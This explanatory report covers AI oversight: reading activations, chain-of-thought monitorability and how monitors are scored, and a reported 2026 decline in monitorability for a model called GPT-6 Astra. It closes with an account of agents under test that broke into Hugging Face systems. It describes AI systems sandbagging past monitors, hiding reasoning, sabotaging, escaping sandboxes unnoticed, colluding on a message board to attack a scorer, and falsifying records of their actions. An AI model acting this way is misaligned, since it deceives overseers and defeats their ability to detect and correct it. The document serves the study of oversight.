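Another approach is to train a language model to read activations and answer questions about them in ordinary words. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues inserted one model's activations into the input of a second model, which they had trained on many such tasks. An engineer could ask the second model which loan the first was going to recommend. One of the paper's four tests used a model that had learned a secret word and would not reveal it. The best of the trained readers did at least as well as earlier activation-based methods on all four tests, and better than any other method on three.

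This is much faster than tracing a circuit, but the reader is a language model and can produce a fluent description that is wrong. It might guess from the topic of the conversation that a chatbot discussing monthly payments intends to recommend the cheaper option. Anyone relying on its description would need to check it with another tool, such as patching.

A model might also be able to report on its own activations. Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Because he knew which concept he had inserted, he could check the model's report. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings,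 and almost never reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing.

Such reports are evidently not pure guesswork, since nothing in the conversation hinted at the concept. But a model that misses four out of five insertions is an unreliable source of information about its own reasoning, and detecting an inserted concept is different from correctly explaining why it rated one loan above another. Mayne and colleagues' finding also suggests that models' accounts of themselves are of limited use, since a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour only slightly better than explanations taken from other models.

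### Access to the tools

Every tool described here needs something that a chatbot's customers do not receive.

| Tool | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, and examples in which the property is known |
| Logit lens | Activations, and the weights that turn the final layer's output into tokens |
| Sparse features | Activations from a very large amount of text, and the computing power to build a dictionary |
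| Circuit tracing | Weights, a dictionary of features, and the ability to change activations during a run |
| Model that describes activations | Activations, and a second model trained to read them |
| The model's own report | Only a conversation, but checking the report requires activations |

Developers guard a model's weights because anyone who obtained them could run the model without its safeguards or sell copies of it. Most regulators have no arrangement for using its activations, and few employ people who could analyse them.

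Even a specialised government tester may work largely from outside the model. None of the UK AI Security Institute's four evaluations of Astra's reasoning involved reading activations. The institute planned to rely on reasoning summaries in its cyber evaluations, but OpenAI reported that in long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing from what the institute received through the ordinary user interface.

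Lack of access also limits what independent researchers can study. Fang and Marks found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could answer in their cipher on request, but they could not examine its activations, so they trained an open-weight model to do the same, which took about a day of computing time. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 much more consistently than Qwen3-235B, but they could examine the internals only of Qwen.

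A regulator's staff could bring their own probes to the developer's premises, or specify tests for the developer to run on its own machines, without taking possession of the weights. The developer could recompute activations when a borrower complains instead of storing them for every customer. Activations depend on the weights and the text, so this works if the developer has kept that version of the model and the complete text of the conversation, including the system prompt and the hidden reasoning.

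## How well a monitor can catch misconduct by reading the reasoning

Tools that read activations are slow or narrow, and few people outside the developers can use them. Developers therefore mostly rely on what a model writes and does to catch misconduct. A monitor is a person or model that reads another model's reasoning or actions to detect misconduct. It is usually a model, because no staff could read thousands of words of reasoning for each of millions of conversations. Tests of this method gave encouraging results until recently, but the results began to worsen in 2026.

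### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from the material it can read. The property might be misconduct, such as deceiving a customer or cheating on a test, or something harmless, such as using a particular theorem.

Suppose the loan chatbot's chain of thought never mentions the bank's instruction and gives the low monthly payment as the reason for recommending loan B. It also contains the line "Early repayment fee unknown, don't bring it up." The chain of thought is unfaithful because it leaves out the instruction that decided the answer. But a monitor looking for systems that keep important information from customers would still catch the chatbot from that line.

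Reasoning can be faithful but impossible to monitor. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of accurate reasoning written in French and a monitor that cannot read French. Monitorability therefore depends on both the model and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise it without any change to the model.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail. The reasoning may omit information the monitor needs, it may express that information in a form that is hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from information that is stated clearly. A better monitor can correct the third failure and some cases of the second, but it cannot recover information that the model never wrote down.

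*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes two steps, one from the model's internal computation to its written reasoning and one from that reasoning to the monitor. Either step can fail while the other works, so good results on monitorability are poor evidence of faithfulness, and vice versa.

### How to score a monitor

A monitor can make two kinds of mistake: it can miss misconduct, or it can raise an alarm about innocent behaviour. Guan and colleagues combine the two in one score:

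*score = true positive rate × true negative rate*

The true positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of clean runs that it does not flag. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 bad runs and 10 of 100 clean ones, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run catches all the misconduct but scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags nothing also scores 0, and one that tosses a coin for each run scores 0.25 on average.

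Researchers more often use a measure called F1, which combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. Its drawback here is that it changes with the amount of misconduct, even if the monitor is exactly as good as before:

| | 100 bad runs, 100 clean | 100 bad runs, 10,000 clean |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Clean runs flagged | 10 | 1,000 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
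| True positive rate × true negative rate | 0.72 | 0.72 |

With F1, a well-behaved model would look harder to monitor than a badly behaved one simply because it had fewer bad runs. The product avoids this, so it suits comparisons between models, but it is less useful to the people who have to answer the alarms. In the second column, they would receive 1,080 alarms, of which 80 were genuine. If only one run in a thousand were bad, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be genuine, and the score would still be 0.72.

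### What the 2025 tests found

OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments in total. The evaluations fall into three types, because the tester needs an independent way of knowing what the model did.

The first type, like the hint test, changes the question, for example by adding a patient's opinion to a medical query. The monitor is always told that the change was made, even when it was not, so that it has to rely on the model's output rather than on differences in its own instructions. The second type uses problems with only a few possible solutions. If a model correctly solves a problem that requires the Chinese remainder theorem, the monitor should be able to find the theorem in the model's reasoning. The third type uses outcomes that a program can check. If a model passes all the tests on a programming task that is impossible to do honestly, it must have cheated, and the monitor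 should find signs that it decided to cheat.

In almost every setting, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did substantially better than one that read only the model's actions and final answers. A monitor that read everything generally did best. In one example from Guan and colleagues, a model learned that nobody would deploy it if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. It then wrote "So choose C to be wrong. Do it." The answer C alone would have looked like an ordinary mistake.

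Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Developers could therefore choose a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation and may lose a little capability, drawbacks that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

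After a model had answered, the testers asked it a follow-up question like "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the resulting reasoning. This also improved detection, particularly for models that had reasoned little the first time. Detection improved less when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the follow-up question, so the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies.

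The results were weakest, with very low monitorability, on Scruples, a set of tests that measures whether a monitor can see that a model is going along with the user's opinion. This matters for ordinary chatbots because their users state opinions all the time, and Mehta found that such opinions were the hints that influenced models most.

OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the three from other companies, but that comparison excluded every test involving tools, and one of the three models had only 8 billion weights. OpenAI also acknowledges that the tests may be unrealistic. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

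### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

If a monitor can find signs of cheating in a chain of thought, a developer could lower the reward during training whenever it finds them. Baker and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, where it learned to pass tests without solving the problems. They had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read its reasoning and found that it was an effective monitor.

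They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training improved the model's behavior, but with too much, the model still cheated at a significant rate and stopped revealing its intent in its reasoning. A model can satisfy such a monitor either by not cheating or by not writing about its cheating, and it gets the same reward for both.

This is the experimental basis for OpenAI's policy of not training its models' chains of thought to look acceptable. Guan and colleagues also deliberately applied this kind of pressure to test whether their evaluations would detect the damage, and the evaluations did.

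Pressure can also be indirect. A developer who rewards short reasoning to save money may train the model to leave things out. A model may also learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in badly scored answers, even if nobody scores the reasoning itself. In 2025, OpenAI looked for such effects in two of its large training runs and found that monitorability rose at first and then changed little. It warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

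### Early 2026: models with little control over their reasoning

A monitor can rely on the reasoning more if the model cannot choose what it reveals. Controllability is a model's ability to shape its chain of thought when instructed to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of this ability in 13 models. The tests used more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word.

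Leading models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised compliance only slightly. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it. One open-weight model, OLMo-3-7B, lost more than 90% of its control during training.

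OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It promised to publish them for each new leading model. Avoiding capital letters is a crude test of whether a model could hide a harmful plan, but a model that cannot avoid them seems unlikely to hide a plan over thousands of tokens.

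That May, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report on how oversight of AI could deteriorate. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher, added a personal view that people could usually catch AI systems when they deliberately did bad things, though perhaps only because people were still "on easy-mode".

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, released that September, compared with earlier models. It reran the 2025 evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as the monitor. For most lengths of reasoning, Astra's chain of thought was less useful to the monitor than Sol's.

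Much of the difference came from how little Astra wrote. With both models set to medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains of thought were far shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and Astra scored lower on almost every test. When OpenAI compared texts of similar length, the gap largely closed for longer texts in three tests, including one on impossible programming tasks.

It did not close in two others, one concerning destructive actions and the other concerning medical questions in which the patient gives an opinion. Over many runs, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning presented what looked like an independent case for each answer. The loan chatbot would do the same if it followed the bank's instruction and wrote only about monthly payments. However, Astra's final answers to the medical questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than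 Sol's did, so on this point someone reading only the answers would have learned more from Astra.

Across all the tests, a monitor that read only actions and answers scored higher with Astra than with Sol. Some of that improvement is misleading. In one test, the monitor scored higher because Astra was worse than Sol at hiding what it had done, and OpenAI traced the gains in two others to the monitor's errors about Sol. A monitor that read everything scored lower with Astra than with Sol at most lengths.

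Control over the reasoning changed even more. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the share that followed the instruction was:

| Model | Instruction followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures are for one range of lengths, so they are not directly comparable with the 15.4% from March. AISI measured control separately and found that Sol complied in 48% of cases and Astra in 93%. The two sets of percentages differ widely, but both rise steeply, and in both, control fell as the reasoning got longer. AISI also found Astra's reasoning generally understandable, though it was compressed and had more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

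### Can monitors still catch Astra?

To measure Astra's ability to hide misconduct, not its tendency to, OpenAI instructed it to misbehave and, in most of the tests, to avoid detection. OpenAI removed the instructions from the record before the monitor read it.

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Monitor reading only the reasoning | Monitor also reading actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage a replica of OpenAI's own systems | Missed Astra substantially more often than Sol | Missed almost nothing |
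| Break out of a restricted environment | Missed some cases, mostly when Astra reasoned little | Missed nothing |
| Attack a decoy storage system | Caught 100%, but substantially fewer once Astra knew of the monitor | Caught 100% |
| Answer questions on dangerous knowledge wrongly | Caught under 11% (Sol: nearly 100%) | Caught almost nothing |
| Do programming tasks badly | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

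Monitors that read the model's actions as well as its reasoning still worked in most of these tests, because sabotage and break-ins require actions, which leave a record even if the reasoning does not mention them. The monitor that OpenAI uses on its live systems was less dependable than the specialised one in the table's first row. It sometimes failed to give Astra's sabotage the top priority, which alerts the security team immediately.

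The decoy test is the most troubling of the first three because, in one version, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning lowered the detection rate, even though the model was not asked to hide anything.

The last two rows concern sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A monitor can learn little from the actions here, because a deliberate mistake looks like a real one. The two columns also used different monitors. The one that read only the reasoning was looking specifically for sandbagging, while the other was the first layer of OpenAI's general system, which caught almost none of Sol's deliberately wrong answers either. Reading everything evidently does not help a monitor much if it is looking for something else. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Regulators have reason to care more about this than the other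 failures, since they often rely on such tests to decide how dangerous a model is.

A further experiment tested the argument by Emmons and colleagues that a model has to write out its steps when a task is hard enough. OpenAI told Astra to solve a difficult mathematics problem in secret while it worked on a programming task. The problems took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read everything and looked for unrelated mathematics caught it every time. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside text about something else.

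That result supports Emmons and colleagues for large hidden tasks, but it may not extend to smaller influences on a decision. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which models needed their written reasoning and monitors still could not identify the factors that had influenced the outcome. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour in models with at most 31 billion weights, and the paper describes its own notion of a key factor as vague. The two findings are compatible, because thousands of words of unrelated algebra are hard to overlook, while a long and necessary comparison of two loans could easily omit the consideration that decided the outcome.

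### Better behaviour, less visibility

Astra did better than Sol on tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. OpenAI cited these improvements as its reason for releasing Astra despite the decline in monitorability.

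The two results are hard to interpret separately because the number of flags depends on how much the monitors can see. Some of the fall could therefore reflect misconduct that they missed. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference if the monitors also saw Astra's actions, but no one, including OpenAI, has measured how much it explains. Apollo did not regard the low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5.

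A model might distort the measurement of its own monitorability. Detection fell when OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on the impossible programming tasks, but did not rise above the normal level when OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable. On this evidence, Astra could make itself look harder to monitor than it normally is, but not easier. Looking easier to monitor would be more dangerous, because it would give developers false confidence in their monitors.

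### Other developers and the December report

Google DeepMind described a milder decline in monitorability in its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes the company as saying that monitoring was "more challenging compared to past models" but that the reasoning remained "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

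On 2 December 2026, AISI published results from its pre-release tests of several companies' models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". This differs markedly from Taylor's comment in May.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account from 凤凰网, reports that Astra could solve problems without written reasoning that take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier got beyond about six minutes. This nearly sevenfold increase is slightly smaller than in AISI's September estimates. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models do this in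 ordinary use.

In one of the tests, AISI had a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, try to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor read only its actions. In the environment with the weakest protection, 45% of its attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

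Actions were enough to catch Astra attacking a decoy, but the monitor that saw only Mythos's actions often missed its misconduct. This weakens the hopeful interpretation of OpenAI's results that monitoring actions can make up for whatever the reasoning no longer reveals. It does not show that Mythos hides its thoughts, because the monitor could not read its reasoning.

Models also seem to be more aware of their situation. According to 凤凰网, in 96% of the runs in one test Mythos considered whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A monitor can at least read such remarks. Outside laboratory tests, OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with their own activity logs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, but their reasoning openly showed what they were doing. METR, an independent evaluation organisation,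 found no evidence that models had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI's explanation starts with general capability. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything can write very little, or write about something else. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was asked for the name of a historical figure and told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. OpenAI found that control over reasoning had increased along with the ability to solve problems without it. This explanation fits both the recovery in Astra's scores when it writes more and its failure to hide mathematics that it needed to write down.

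But two abilities can rise together because of a common cause, and only a few models are available for comparison. Reinforcement learning left OpenAI's earlier models about as monitorable as before and greatly reduced control in OLMo, whereas Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. Greater capability alone does not obviously explain this reversal, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released Astra.

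The online commentary *astra is hard to monitor* notes that if capability is the whole explanation, every better model will be harder to monitor, and calls this prospect "extremely bad news". A specific mistake in training would be a less worrying explanation, since a developer could correct it.

Astra's reported use of recurrent depth makes its architecture an obvious possible cause of the fall in monitorability. OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not account for the rise in control, but it did not publish the comparison behind this statement, which does not cover the whole fall in monitorability. The decline that Google reported counts slightly against an explanation specific to Astra, unless Gemini 4 Argon has a similar design.

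Another possibility is that models have read about monitoring. Their training text now includes many articles and papers about laboratories that search chains of thought for misconduct, and *astra is hard to monitor* criticises OpenAI for not considering this. This would help explain why a bare mention of a monitor changes Astra's behaviour and why Gemini wrote about its evaluators, but the evidence is only circumstantial. Pre-training comes before reinforcement learning, so text read then cannot by itself explain why Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning, although the later stage might have taught the model to use what it had read. A developer could test the idea by training two small models, one with such documents and one without.

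The remaining explanation is that developers have unintentionally penalised the reasoning. This has happened at OpenAI, which accidentally took some models' chains of thought into account when scoring them during reinforcement learning. The company investigated and concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research judged that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. For Astra, OpenAI was "fairly confident" that there had been no significant direct pressure of this kind.

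The word "direct" does not rule out indirect kinds, especially a reward for brevity, which would fit a model whose main fault is that it writes too little. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training a model to reason more briefly need not make it harder to monitor. But those experiments used fairly small models and did not include long tasks with tools, where the concern is greatest. Outsiders do not know how strongly OpenAI rewarded short reasoning in Astra, so a reward for brevity may be the explanation with the least published evidence for or against it.

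### Attempts to reverse the decline

Developers may be able to train for monitorability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that an extra stage of training made models, including some whose monitorability had already deteriorated, easier to monitor in a range of settings. It also made their reasoning more faithful. This training rewards reasoning for being informative, whereas Baker and colleagues penalized it for being incriminating. It is not yet clear whether the improvement would last through further training or hold up in a model that was actively trying to avoid detection.

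A developer can also still use the measures from 2025: having its model reason for longer, asking it follow-up questions, or using a smaller model for sensitive work. Longer reasoning restored much of Astra's monitorability, but it costs more on every question, and customers who pay per token and cannot read the reasoning have little reason to want more of it.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misconduct that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it did not specify the limit.

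## Why an opaque system is harder to oversee

GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor in tests but was harder to monitor. Someone who cared only about behaviour might consider that a good exchange. The argument against this view has five steps:

1. Oversight is the ability to detect, explain, correct and assign responsibility for what a system does.
2. Different internal processes can produce the same observed behaviour.
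3. These processes can lead to different behaviour in situations that no test covered.
4. Insight into the process helps an overseer tell them apart.
5. Without that insight, an overseer has to rely on behaviour alone and so knows less.

The conclusion is only a comparison. An overseer who sees nothing but behaviour may still know enough for some purposes.

### What an overseer has to do

*Loss of Oversight*, AISI's May 2026 report (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), divides oversight into auditing a system before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. At any of these stages, an overseer may have to explain and correct behaviour as well as detect it.

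Suppose a regulator finds that the bank's chatbot recommends the five-year loan to most borrowers, including many who could afford the cheaper one. The answers alone are enough to detect this, but they fit several causes:

| Possible cause | Correction | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's system prompt favours the five-year loan | Delete the instruction | The bank |
| Training rewarded answers that people liked, and people like low monthly payments | Retrain the model | The developer |
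| The model makes mistakes when it adds up interest over long periods | Give it a calculator | The developer, and the bank if it never checked |

The definition of oversight includes explanation because repairing a system requires more knowledge than stopping it. A regulator could order the bank to switch off its chatbot without knowing why it fails, just as a regulator can take a toaster off the market without knowing why it catches fire. But switching off the chatbot would also deprive borrowers of its good advice, and a new chatbot could have the same fault.

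### The same behaviour from different processes

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 pairs of loans, and in every pair the shorter loan costs less overall. A model that compares total interest will pass every test, but so will one that always picks the shorter loan. Then a borrower asks whether to take $10,000 at 14% over three years or at 6% over five. The three-year loan costs about $2,300 in interest and the five-year loan about $1,600, so the model that always picks the shorter loan will recommend the one that costs about $700 more.

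A tester who thought of this shortcut could expose it with one question. But a model could have learned many other shortcuts, and the tester cannot tell from 1,000 correct answers which one to look for.

Drawing the tests at random from real conversations helps testers estimate how often a model fails. If the model passes all 1,000 such tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.3% of conversations. That still allows up to about 30,000 failures in ten million conversations. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

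A model that detects tests may behave differently in them than in ordinary use. Testers can disguise a test as ordinary use, but models increasingly recognise the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the benchmarks. A model that games a benchmark can get the same score as a well-aligned one.

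Two processes that lead to the same behaviour in tests may lead to different behaviour elsewhere. An overseer needs to know which process a system uses, because someone will eventually use the system in a situation that the tests did not include.

### How much a remark in the reasoning is worth

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, and a 90% chance that it behaves well everywhere. The model then passes its safety tests. If both kinds of model are equally likely to pass, the probability that it behaves well only when tested stays at 10%, however many tests it passes.

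The regulator then gets permission to read the model's reasoning. Suppose that conditional models mention being tested in 60% of runs and sincere ones in 5%. Of 1,000 models, 100 would be conditional and 900 sincere. If each did one run, 60 conditional models and 45 sincere ones would mention a test. A mention therefore raises the probability that the model is conditional to 60 out of 105:

*(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 57%*

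The remaining 40 conditional models and 855 sincere ones would not mention a test, so if the reasoning doesn't mention one, the probability that the model is conditional falls to 40 out of 895, or about 4.5%. The regulator learns more about whether the model is conditional from one page of its reasoning than from a thousand passed tests.

The result depends on how different the two rates are:

| Conditional models mention a test | Sincere models mention a test | Probability after a mention | Probability after silence |
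|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 14% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, conditional models report awareness of tests no more often than sincere ones, because their reasoning is unfaithful. The regulator therefore cannot tell the two kinds of model apart by reading it. Insight helps only if the text, or whatever else the overseer examines, differs between them.

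The middle row is closer to the current situation. In about 41% of samples at one setting, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation. A sincere model could easily notice the same signs, so a mention alone is weak evidence of insincerity. It would be stronger evidence if the model wrote that it had better refuse because this might be a test.

Nobody knows the true rates for a new model. The experiments in which OpenAI told Astra to misbehave can help estimate the rate for conditional models, but a model that misbehaves on instruction may write differently from one that misbehaves without being asked.

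A model's activations could provide evidence when its text does not. Henry argues in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that testing fails if a model behaves differently when watched, but reading what the model is computing might still work. He also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which warns that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours".

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

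The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argued that doctors rightly rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Evidence that patients do better with these treatments justifies their use. London concluded that people should likewise judge medical AI by how well it performs in careful trials, and that insisting on explanations could mean giving up accuracy.

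A plausible explanation can also mislead people into continuing a harmful practice. Doctors once gave heart attack patients certain drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. A trial found more deaths among the patients who took the drugs than among those who did not.

London's argument is convincing for the kind of system he had in mind, such as a program that identifies tumours in scans. If its weights stay fixed and the trial's patients resemble later ones, a hospital can reasonably use it without knowing how it works. Unlike lithium, however, a conditional model would act differently because it was in a trial. A chatbot may also get a new system prompt from every company that uses it and a new version every few months, so evidence from one trial soon goes out of date.

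Medicine also benefits when researchers can explain how a drug works. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, some of which protect the stomach lining. This explained why aspirin could cause ulcers. Aspirin was worth taking before then, but doctors knew less about its risks, which is consistent with the numbered argument.

London's point also implies that an overseer needs performance tests and working procedures as well as insight into the model. Even a complete account of how the chatbot compares loans would not show a regulator whether the bank checks the chatbot's advice or handles complaints.

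### Skill that nobody can put into words

A second objection is that much expert judgement cannot be put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before the measurements change. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with a neural network's estimates of how good each position was. A person could follow the search as a series of board positions, but the network had learned to make its estimates from an enormous number of games. If AlphaGo could have played only moves that it could justify in words, it would have played much worse.

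Requiring explanations can also produce inaccurate ones. A Go master who has to explain every move may invent a reason for a move that came from intuition. If someone refutes that reason, the master may abandon a good move. A developer who rewards a model for giving a tidy reason for every answer could likewise teach it to invent reasons, which would give users an even less accurate account of how the model works.

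This is a good argument against requiring a verbal justification for every judgement. But the numbered argument requires insight that helps to tell processes apart, and that insight need not consist of reasons. A nurse can say how many similar patients she has seen and how often her suspicions were right. An engineer could probe a model's activations to check whether the model detects a test, even if nobody can explain how it does so.

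AlphaGo is also unusually easy to judge, because every game ends in a win or a loss. A borrower may not discover for years that the chatbot gave poor advice, and a system is harder to oversee by its results alone when they take that long to appear.

### False reassurance

The most serious objection is that plausible reasoning may make overseers less careful. In the experiments with students and other readers, people who saw a model's reasoning still accepted many wrong answers, and some of the formats they liked best made errors harder to find. If reading the reasoning makes overseers overconfident, they could be better off not reading it.

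To illustrate this with the invented figures, suppose the regulator assumes that conditional models mention tests in 60% of runs, but this one has learned to mention them in only 5%, the same rate as a sincere model. After three runs with no mention of tests, the regulator's estimate that the model is conditional would fall from 10% to 0.8%. The correct figure would still be 10%, so reading the runs would have made the estimate less accurate.

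The regulator can correct for this by allowing for the possibility that the model hides its awareness. If the regulator thinks a conditional model is as likely as not to do so, a single mention still raises the probability to 42%, but no number of runs without a mention can lower it below about 5.3%. Incriminating text therefore deserves considerable weight, much more than innocent text does.

Many researchers see monitoring written reasoning as roughly this: imperfect but useful. Korbak and colleagues, including Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, defended it on those grounds. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) said they had the impression that their team's work had made other researchers less likely to dismiss written reasoning as unfaithful. Hint tests give some support to that dismissal, but they don't show that monitoring written reasoning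 is useless.

Overseers can also reduce the danger by testing themselves. A developer can mix records of known misconduct with ordinary ones and measure how often its monitors and staff miss the misconduct. A regulator who reads only innocent-looking samples chosen by the developer can't measure how often it would miss misconduct.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a browser to carry out a task on its own. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

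OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days on its premises and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw chains of thought. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

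From the actions alone, the break-in looks like an attempt to steal the test answers. The agents' reasoning and messages suggest that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test, and they were already confident of this. The two motives suggest different corrections, because better protection for the answers would do little for an agent with no honest way to pass. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes difficult tasks "without a safe exit" in its discussion of causes.

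The reasoning also showed that the agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined it to help the other agents' research into cheating. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an online explainer, agents explicitly asked themselves in at least 20 transcripts whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating or hacking. Three considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any tried to.

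METR found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the record showed "SPOOFTEST", and the agent wrote in its reasoning that the substitution had worked. In the cases METR saw where agents wrote about altering transcripts, the aim was to fool the scorer rather than people, on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

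In this case, the agents' reasoning helped to reveal that part of the record of their actions was false, although investigators usually trust such a record more than a suspect's own account. The agents seemed uninterested in altering their chains of thought. METR was unsure why, but suggested that OpenAI's practice of not training on chains of thought might have left the models unconcerned about a scorer reading them. If so, that practice helped the investigation. METR also warned that it could have missed more skilful tampering.

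### What the investigators could not find out

The records left some important questions open. METR could not run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the episode with one detail changed, such as making the task solvable, to see whether the agents would still have cheated. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

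There was also far more reasoning than three people could read. They mostly delegated the analysis to AI agents, which METR described as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of computing from OpenAI. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others.

Henry noticed that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91 pages. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's internal computation during the incident. Afterwards, nobody could run the model to examine it. The investigators learned a great deal from what the agents wrote, but had no independent way to check whether the reasoning in it had driven the agents' actions.

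### What OpenAI lost by not monitoring

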